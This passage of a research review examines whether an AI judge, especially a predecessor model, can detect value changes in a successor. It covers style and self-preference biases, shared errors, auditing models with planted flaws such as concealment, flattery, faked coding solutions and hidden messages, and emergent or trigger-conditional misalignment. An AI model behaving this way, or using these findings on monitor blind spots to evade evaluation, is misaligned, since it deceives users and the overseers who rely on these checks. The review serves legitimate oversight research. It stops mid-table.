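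GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded answers, but all five newer judges marked them down, even though the instructions told them to ignore length. They often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. The newer judges reacted at least as strongly as the two 2024 judges to answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Across the tests of padding and tone, the five judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%.

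Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or tearful rewrite could make an explanation harder to follow, so bias may not account for the whole fall. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which is as consistent with a real loss of clarity as with a weakness the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human ratings of the same texts could settle the question.

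They also tested eight typed decision models, a newer and much cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the typical accuracy of these models dropped from 99% to 42%. In most of the tests, the probabilities indicated which verdicts were fragile, since 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. But emotional tone overturned confident verdicts too.

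The results also depended on which answers the researchers padded. A judge that dislikes padding looks accurate if only the worse answers are padded, and its bias appears only when the better answers are.

Layout can matter more than length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call these a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the formatted answer by 76 percentage points. The margin was 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 and 10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average.

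The same judges differed even in the direction of their length preference. When one answer was a wordier version of the other, Llama 3.3 preferred the longer one by 44 points, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one by 12. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore had a strong preference about layout but only a weak one about length, so calling it a robust or biased judge would be misleading without naming the feature of style.

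*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no effect of length when 21 judges compared ordinary pairs of chatbot answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The judges included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both strongly preferred longer answers in Soumik's test.

The two results can both be right. Extra length in ordinary answers is sometimes useful detail and sometimes waffle, so a judge that rewards the first and penalises the second may show no overall correlation between length and verdict. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) supports this reading. Across 15 judges, obvious filler made an answer less likely to win, while many of the judges favoured elaboration that looked substantial. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly neutral towards such elaboration. The judges that favoured it risk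 rewarding an evasive reply that looks thorough, such as one that covers ventilation, extension leads and the manual but omits the thermostat.

### From one reply to a model's values

In all of these experiments, judges rate the harm or quality of individual replies or pick the better of two. A check on a successor's values covers many conversations, so a bias that distorts single verdicts doesn't necessarily distort the overall result.

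In the earlier example, the successor hides the thermostat fault from 40% of customers, and the predecessor hid it from 2%. If a familiar style caused the judge to miss a fifth of the evasions, as the token refusal did with GPT-4o-mini, the measured rate would be 32% instead of 40%. If the judge missed 2.1% of them, the effect of tone alone on the same model, the measured rate would be about 39%. In both cases, the increase from 2% would be obvious.

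A shared style would make smaller changes between the two models harder to see, but it would affect the verdicts on both. If the true rates of bad behavior were 2% for the predecessor and 5% for the successor, a judge that missed a fifth of the cases from each would report 1.6% and 4%. The gap would shrink from 3 points to 2.4, but the successor's reported rate would still be two and a half times the predecessor's. Collecting more transcripts would not restore the missing 0.6 points, because the style is the same in all of them.

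This arithmetic assumes that the judge would recognise every evasion written in a neutral style, which the experiments give some reason to doubt. The harmful replies in the wrapper study contained the offending text, whereas an evasive reply is bad because of what it leaves out. The judge has to know about the thermostat to notice that the warning is missing. GPT-4o-mini's errors also depended on the subject. The token refusal flipped 46% of its verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. These groups are small, but the results suggest that a reassuring introduction misleads the judge more often when the harmful reply is ordinary prose, like the heater reply, than when it contains something as recognisable as code.

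The arithmetic also assumes that the judge answers one factual question about each reply. A single score for "honesty" or "care" would make it easier for the judge to weight things as Feuer and colleagues found, with a light penalty for a wrong fact and a very heavy one for an unpleasant tone. A judge with those priorities could pass a warm reply that evaded the question, but it would be even more likely to fail a curt one that disclosed the facts. On this evidence, an AI judge wrongly rejecting an abrasive successor with sound values is at least as serious a risk as it wrongly approving a charming successor with bad ones.

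## Experiments on whether judges favour their own model family

A successor can resemble its predecessor in many small ways at once, because the two usually share much of their training data and methods. Making a text warmer or longer doesn't reproduce that resemblance. Other researchers have therefore given judges real answers from related and unrelated models. They look for family preference, which means that a judge favours models of its own family more than other judges favour those same models.

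### Separating family preference from quality

Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 chatbot prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total. No model judged its own answers, so any judge that favoured its own family was favouring a different model from that family.

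If a judge picked the same answer in both orders, that answer scored 1 and the other scored 0. If it picked a different answer each time, both scored 0.5. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers, and each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly measured how good its family's answers were. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. By this measure the Qwen judge looks strongly biased, with support of 0.620 for its own family and 0.460 for the others, and the Yi judge looks fair, at 0.497 and 0.501. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, and even an unbiased Qwen judge would have preferred the better answers.

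Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Yi's answers got 0.497 from the Yi judge and an average of 0.421 from the other three. All four judges scored the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the 0.076 difference. The Yi judge had looked fair only because its preference for Yi's answers roughly offset their weakness.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Gap | Other judges' support for this family | Lift |
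|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The lift averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Llama's lift is 0.034 rather than 0.033 because of rounding.

A little algebra shows what the two comparisons measure. Suppose that

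> support = 0.5 + strength of the family's answers + extra support from this judge for this family

The strengths sum to zero across the families, and the extras sum to zero for each judge and for each family. The gap then equals 4/3 × (strength + extra), and the lift equals 4/3 × extra. Strength drops out of the lift because it is the same for every judge. The factor of 4/3 arises because the other judges also favour their own families, at this family's expense. A lift of 6.7 points therefore means that the judge gives its own family about 5 points more support than a judge that favours nobody would.

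The result held up when the team varied the analysis. Two people compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and adding the verdicts on which they agreed left the family effect almost unchanged. All 72 alternative analyses gave a positive lift, between 3.9 and 23.1 points. The main estimate may be low, because the judges often picked whichever answer came first. Gemma's choice changed with the order in 78.8% of pairs, and such pairs count as ties, which hides any preference. Among pairs where the judge was consistent, the lift was 21.1 points, but more of those pairs came from steadier judges such as Qwen, so Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected figure.

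Poor judging can also look like family preference. A judge that chose at random would score every family at 0.5. For Yi, that would be 0.079 above the other judges' score, slightly more than the lift the Yi judge showed, so the Yi result alone can't distinguish a biased judge from one that chooses poorly. The Gemma result is more convincing because the other judges scored Gemma below 0.5 and its own judge scored it above, and random choices pull a score towards 0.5 but not past it. Roytburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about judges that favour their own answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias they measured exceeded the level in their control group.

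Not every judge favours its own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same comparison to feedback on stories. In that comparison, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge supported its own family 2.78 percentage points less than the other judges did.

### Mistakes that judges overlook in relatives

A judge can prefer answers from its own model family and still notice when they are wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to false acceptance. Their judges decided whether an output met a specific requirement that a program could also check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular code test. The researchers counted how often judges marked failed requirements as met.

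They then divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its relatives' failures by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes relatives' failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The ratios exclude the judge's own outputs. No program could supply the right answers for the medical conversations, so they used a majority vote of five large models instead.

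| Judge | Following instructions | Code tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |

Most of the ratios are modest, and in the medical conversations two judges were harsher on models from their own family than on other models. GPT-5's ratio on code is large, but GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so the two rates being compared may both be small. A strong model's mistakes may also be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained GPT-5's treatment of its own code, where the ratio was about 20. When they compared only outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest,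 so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate but not more even-handed. When the researchers set its reasoning effort explicitly, its accuracy on the instruction-following task rose from 84% to about 92%, but its family ratio also rose, from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53. In the medical conversations, judges were more lenient towards their own outputs on communication and emergency referrals than on factual accuracy. Judging whether a customer received a safety warning is arguably more like judging an emergency referral than checking punctuation.

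### Familiarity, recognition or a label

Researchers disagree about why a judge would favour its own model family. The two main explanations, both from 2024, are familiarity (Wataoka and colleagues) and self-recognition (Panickssery and colleagues).

Awuni and colleagues' data partly support the idea that judges favour their own family because its answers are familiar. After the team allowed for quality and length, sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of winning by about 35%. Once they also allowed for how predictable the judge found each answer, the increase was about 12%. On the analysis's logarithmic scale, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The team calls this fall descriptive, not causal. Similar training, for instance, could make a relative's answers both easier to predict and closer to what the judge considers good, without the first causing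 the second. The team recommends a direct test that varies the predictability of answers while keeping their quality fixed, but did not run one.

However, when they used a separate model to measure the texts' overall similarity in meaning and style, this measure did not significantly predict the judges' support (p = 0.91). This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which a judge rewards whatever broadly resembles its own writing. It is weaker evidence about specific stylistic habits, because the measure doesn't isolate features such as lists, markdown or hedging.

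Predictability also explained only part of a judge's preferences in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which examines a judge that compares answers in different languages. The judge's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9–16% of the variation. The judge still leaned towards English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Pombal and colleagues found better support for recognition as an explanation. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then separated the outputs each model claimed from those it didn't. On code tests, the judges wrongly passed their own failures 1.88 times as often as other models' failures when they recognised the output, but only 0.72 times as often when they didn't. Familiarity explained less of the bias, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs judges found most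 predictable. However, the outputs a model recognises may also be its most typical ones, so recognition may not cause the leniency.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes a more direct intervention, replacing two words of an answer with synonyms. This made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were the worse ones, which suggests that small habits of wording affect judges' preferences. But new words also change how predictable a text is, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

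In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between how often a judge chose its own answer and how often a panel of other strong models chose it. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing models' answers in full, using the same "attractive" or humorous style for both, and had the judges compare them again.

| Judge | New style | Self-preference before (points) | After (points) |
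|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat version | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chat version | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Removing the differences in style cut self-preference by 30% to 62% in these cases. The rest may come from content, such as which points an answer includes, or from style differences that the rewriting didn't remove. The team checked that the rewritten answers kept their meaning by plotting numerical representations of the texts, a method that could easily miss the omission of a single warning. Larger models showed less self-preference before the rewriting. Among chat versions of Qwen 2.5, it fell from 41.7 points in the smallest model to 2.1 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

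### Do judges need to know the author?

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain why the label "your own selection" raised scores, since a label doesn't make a text more predictable. But their experiments left little style to detect: the first used ready-made sentences, and in the follow-up a single model rewrote all the research proposals in a uniform style. The experiments therefore show that a label can move scores without any help from style, but not how much style would do without a label. (Anthropic has run a label test on Claude too, which a later section covers.)

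In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on ordinary text without telling them who had written it. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question and was told not to guess who had written them. Like Awuni and colleagues, the researchers held the answer fixed, comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven judges.

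Every judge favoured its own answers. On average, it ranked them 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of judge matters here as much as it did with style wrappers. The effect was just as strong without a rubric, at 1.26 places. In simulated doctor-patient consultations, it was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on conversation length.

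For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the names of the models that wrote them shown. Self-preference was 1.24 places without names and fell by 0.094 places with them, so names were not necessary for the effect. This looks inconsistent with the label experiment, where the label "your own" raised scores. One possible reason is that a model may not connect its name with itself, which would make the name a weaker cue than the word "own".

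The medical study also shows that rubric scores can easily mislead. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge scores its own answers strictly but marks rival answers down even further. A developer who looked only at Terra's scores for its own family would conclude that it underrated its family's answers.

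Doctors had not yet finished checking the answers, so in some cases the model's rating of its own answer may have been right and the other seven judges' ratings wrong. Clinical questions leave room for reasonable disagreement, and a model that gives weight to a certain kind of evidence will include it in its answers and reward it as a judge. The same could happen with values, since a predecessor trained to disclose faults should prefer replies that disclose them, as a developer would want.

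Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure can't separate a preference for relatives from a preference for a model's own answers, because it includes each model's verdict on itself. The arithmetic nevertheless suggests that relatives benefited a great deal. Each family had two models, so half of the verdicts in the average concerned the judge's own answers and half its sibling's. If judges had given siblings no advantage, the family figure would have been only about 0.6. If every verdict counted equally, the two published averages imply an advantage of roughly 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for its sibling's.

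### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that using a judge from another developer only partly prevents favouritism, because judges also favour unrelated models that make mistakes similar to their own.

They measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance. For example, if two models are each right on 90% of questions, by chance they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The team's own measure refines this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gives to each option.

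Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to agree with an accurate judge. But after the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

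The likely mechanism is shared error rather than style. A judge that has learned something false will mark the same false statement as correct. If the predecessor has learned that these thermostats never stick, it won't penalise a successor for failing to mention that they do. Shared errors mainly hide faults that the successor inherited. The predecessor has a better chance of detecting faults that are new in the successor, because it doesn't share them.

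Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, which makes judges from other families less independent than they seem. Pombal and colleagues saw the same problem in a panel of five judges from five families. The judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict on 60 outputs, all written for instructions that every model had failed. The correct verdict was always "failed", so the agreement could only come from shared errors.

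Training on the same data can also make models from different families more alike. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, their self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' released chat versions. One reading is that the two models had started to write alike, so each favoured its own answers less. A judge from another company may therefore be more similar to the model it judges than it appears, if both companies trained on similar material.

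### What the sizes would mean for a predecessor

How much family preference matters depends on what the developer compares. Suppose a successor must win at least half of its comparisons with a rival company's model. If judges from other families would choose it 44% of the time, a lift of 6.7 points from family preference would raise its win rate to 50.7%, just enough to pass. Comparisons between models are often that close. In one leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues examined, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.09 percentage points.

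If the predecessor instead scores both its own conversations and the successor's, much of the bias should cancel out, because both benefit from it. By the medical study's estimates, a judge favours its own answers by 1.4 places and its sibling's by 1.2, which would leave the successor at a slight disadvantage. Much of the bias should also cancel out when the predecessor chooses between two candidate successors that sound alike, since both would receive a similar bonus.

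Overlooked faults are more serious. A judge might miss 5% of evasive replies from unrelated models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's family ratio on code, 1.62, it would miss about 8% of those from a relative. A successor that hid the thermostat fault from 40% of customers would then appear to hide it from 37%, which is still too many to overlook. With GPT-5's ratio of 11.91, the judge would miss about 60% of a relative's evasive replies. A successor that hid the fault from 5% of customers would then appear to hide it from 2%, and would pass a test that allowed up to 3%. These ratios come from code, and nobody has measured them for evasive replies.

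Most of the related models in these experiments are also siblings rather than successors. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B are two sizes of the same generation, as are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A successor may have new training data, new methods and a revised character, which could make it less familiar to the judge than a sibling.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues come closer, because their nine models include Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used human ratings to predict the score each judge should give an answer, allowing for the judge's overall strictness. Claude and GPT judges scored models from their own family higher than predicted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the best models, so a shift of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 could change which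 of two leading models ranked higher. The analysis gives only one figure per family, which combines older models judging newer ones with newer models judging older ones. It also counts as bias any preference that a judge shares with its family but not with the human raters, including a preference for answers that are better in ways the raters missed.

Only *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports how a model judged its successors. It covers models that handle both images and text, and finds that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. The paper suggests that this is because they inherited much of LLaVA-1.5's training process. If so, a successor that shared most of that training could still be favoured after a further stage changed its values, though none of these panels included such a model.

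## Evidence on whether values can change while style stays

A familiar style can cause a false acceptance only if some successors keep the style after their values have changed. Researchers have built many models that misbehave in particular situations and act normally elsewhere, and the conduct of real model families changes from one release to the next. However, each study measured either conduct or style, but not both. The results show that such a successor is possible, but not how common it would be.

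### Test models with planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, which it rarely admits to when asked.

| When the behaviour appears | What the model does |
|---|---|
| In many ordinary replies | Flatters the user; promotes itself; encourages emotional attachment |
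| As a conversation goes on | Becomes far more peppy; becomes defensive about the dignity of objects |
| When a user is wrong or might harm an animal | Agrees with the error; withholds information |
| On certain topics | Favours Russia's interests; doubts AI regulation; invents citations about AI safety |
| In certain technical tasks | Fakes solutions to impossible coding problems; writes exploitable reward functions; hides messages in synthetic data |
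| With certain users | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |

The five behaviours in the first two rows affect the general feel of a conversation, so a predecessor might well notice them. The other nine should leave most conversations looking normal.

To score detection, the team had an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Another model checked whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. This measure is generous, since one correct guess in ten counts as a success. The audits also don't measure false alarms, because every model in the collection has a flaw.

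The best methods took the model out of its usual role. In one, the model continued plain text with no chat format, in another it wrote the user's next message, and in a third the auditor supplied the first words of the model's reply. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for these methods, success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, they did no better than chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse, and one that pushed the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model often reported faults it didn't have.

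The model that praised only Anthropic researchers shows why these methods can help. In ordinary chat, the auditor rarely found the flaw because the auditor had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked there, and the auditor followed up on that clue. The auditor then found the flaw in 15 of 16 audits in one group and 14 of 16 in another.

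The behaviour most like the evasive heater reply is withholding information from users who might harm animals. Auditors using only chat found it in 60 of 64 audits, so concealment isn't always hard to find, at least for an auditor that can ask follow-up questions, which a judge that only scores finished transcripts can't do. Other behaviours were much harder to find. Auditors using only chat found the habit of agreeing with users' errors in just 17 of 64 audits, and on the hardest group of models no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

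The auditors also confused style with values. For the model that grew steadily more peppy, they had summaries that directly described its rising enthusiasm, but they mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. A judge that made the same mistake about a sound successor could wrongly reject it.

Sheshadri and colleagues report no measure of tone. In a check for side effects, three of the models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's ability to follow instructions, and a comparison with the original found some invented facts and off-topic tangents. Half of the 56 models learned their behaviour from conversations written by a Claude model, which may well have changed their voice. So the AuditBench models usually behave normally despite their changed conduct, but it isn't clear that they still sound like Llama.

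Anthropic tested three auditing agents on similar models in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A second agent investigated a model trained to keep a goal secret and found the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic combined the findings of many parallel runs. Its success depended largely on searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity, which suggests that conversation alone revealed little.

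The third agent writes tests for a behaviour that someone has named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A developer who suspects that a successor hides product faults therefore has a much better chance of finding out than one who asks only whether anything has changed. Anthropic's account doesn't cover the models' style either.

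### Questioning the old and new models side by side

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, came closer to a developer's comparison of predecessor and successor, because their auditor could question a model both before and after it changed. They used 13 GPT models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new examples. Eight were harmful and five were meant to be harmless. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave each a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated how many harmful models it would catch at a given rate of false alarms.

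| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms (%) | Caught at 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the old and new models | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| All tools together | 56.2 | 60.1 |

An auditor that assigned risk scores at random would catch 1% of the harmful models in the first column and 5% in the second. Questioning the two models side by side did barely better. The harmful models looked relatively safe under ordinary questioning, and several misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger or code. The auditor could often work out from the training data what to try, which explains why the data helped so much.

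The results in the 1% column are fragile because they rest on 100 audits of harmless models, where a single false alarm is 1%. One combination of tools caught 4.2% of harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at 5%. The harmful models were also built to imitate deliberate attacks, so their faults are probably harder to detect than those of a model that changed by accident. The result is still a reason for caution about judges that see only conversations. A developer has the successor's training data and could let the auditor search it.

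Egler and colleagues did not measure style. Their auditor was a Claude model examining GPT models, so a preference for its own model family can't explain its failures. A judge with no attachment to the predecessor's style can still miss a change that ordinary questions don't reveal.

### When narrow training changes a model audibly

Emergent misalignment is the main evidence on the other side. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. A predecessor would be unlikely to mistake this for the old character, even if it liked the prose style. Later experiments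 produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice in many fields, and even on data in which each example was harmless.

These results support the view that style and values move together, because a small change in training altered the model's whole character. But they don't show that its tone changed, since a model can recommend something harmful politely. Domingues and colleagues checked the model's coherence, ability and refusal rate, but not its tone.

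They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including toxic language, deception, invented facts and sycophancy. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often differed in which behaviours had increased. A model that became abusive would be easy to recognise as different, but one that became more sycophantic might sound warmer than its predecessor.

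A model's description of itself can also stay the same while its behavior changes. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. They showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned AI system and a misaligned one, and asked it 150 times which it resembled. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

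| Training examples | Chose the misaligned description (%) | Questions with a harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice (three models) | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Bad security advice | 0 | 97 |
| Bad legal advice | 0 | 92 |

The last three models kept describing themselves as aligned. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own replies next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write, it chose its own reply 97% of the time if the reply was harmless but only 14% if it was harmful. A predecessor that interviewed such a model about its values would hear reassuring answers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a familiar character with changed conduct, although self-description is only one part of a persona and Weckauff and colleagues didn't measure tone. The models' self-descriptions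 also changed somewhat. On a separate self-assessment, the same three models rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen.

Emergent misalignment does not always show in ordinary conversation either. The first experiments trained models only on bad examples, whereas a developer's training data would contain a few bad examples among many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

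Training on insecure code gave a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones also left some misalignment that appeared only with such cues.

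This fits the idea that reinforcement learning can split a model's character, although these experiments trained models to imitate examples instead. It also makes the change easy to miss by chance. Suppose a predecessor reads 1,000 of a successor's conversations, of which ten concern the sea, and the successor misbehaves in 5% of conversations about the sea. The chance that it behaves well in all ten is about 60%. In that case, even a perfect judge would pass the successor, because the transcripts would contain no misbehavior.

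Dubiński and colleagues didn't check whether the models kept their original style in ordinary conversation. The models probably did, at least roughly, because the good examples in the insecure-code mixtures were written by GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o. If so, these models are the best candidates for having a familiar style but changed values. Their faults appear when certain subjects or formats come up.

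### What changes between real releases

All of these models come from experiments designed to produce bad behaviour. Evidence from ordinary releases is less dramatic and harder to interpret.

The average movement of 8.0 percentage points in *The Moving Target* comes from four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each family contributed three generations, or two steps from one generation to the next, and the researchers scored each step on five tests, which gives the 40 comparisons. With 200 questions per test, chance alone would produce an average movement of about 2.2 points, so most of the change is real. The average was still 7.7 points among steps where the new model was as large as the old one, so size alone doesn't explain the change.

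A real change in a score does not necessarily reflect a change in values. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7% in the next generation. The test was multiple choice, with responses limited to about 50 words. One of the three prompts required reasoning before the answer, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length could have run out of space and lost points without becoming less truthful. Four of the five tests were also non-standard versions, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

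The scores show that behaviour can change between models in the same family. Nearly half of the changes in score were declines, so a developer can't assume that a successor is at least as truthful or fair as the model before it. The tests extracted only a single letter from each answer, so they don't measure whether the models still sounded alike.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured something closer to a value. Models from five companies decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran each available model 5,400 times in September 2025 and again a year later, and compared four models with the successors their companies offered in 2026.

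Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities, so the direction of that bias stayed the same from predecessor to successor. But the overall pattern of preferences, including those for gender and origin, changed in all four pairs. DeepSeek changed the most. The older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities than other founders, and it gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor was 33 points more likely to fund them, but gave them about €9,000 more.

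Only the OpenAI pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran on the same day. Timing matters because a company can alter a model without changing its name. GPT-4.1 had a different pattern of preferences a year later. Its premium for elite universities was about four fifths of its earlier size, although the evidence for that drop is weak. Some of the differences in the other three pairs may therefore have little to do with the successor. The overall pattern still clearly differed between the two OpenAI models, but the change in the elite premium alone was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

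The shared direction of the bias isn't good evidence of inheritance either, because a Claude model with no predecessor in the study was biased in the same direction. Facchini suggests that all of the models learned the bias from similar data. A predecessor and successor can therefore share a bias because nearly every model has it.

Each answer in this experiment was a single line giving a decision and an amount. The answers had almost no style, and no judge could have detected the bias by reading them one at a time. Facchini could see it only by comparing thousands of decisions. If a successor's values change in this way, who judges it matters less than whether anyone runs matched cases and counts the results.

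*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also reports that values measured by survey shifted across successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and that post-training moved different models in different directions. But *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values ten leading models declared and the choices they made. A successor could therefore change its survey answers without changing its conduct, or the reverse.

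### How much of its voice a family keeps

The other half of the question is whether successors sound like their predecessors. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify which model had written a reply. Given replies from eight families, a classifier named the right family 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Word choice was the most useful single clue, with 80% accuracy, while layout and punctuation alone gave 52%. Accuracy was still 56% after another model had paraphrased each reply and the researchers had removed the formatting.

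Telling two versions from the same family apart was usually much harder. Here a classifier that guessed would be right half the time.

| Versions compared | Correct identifications (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66 |
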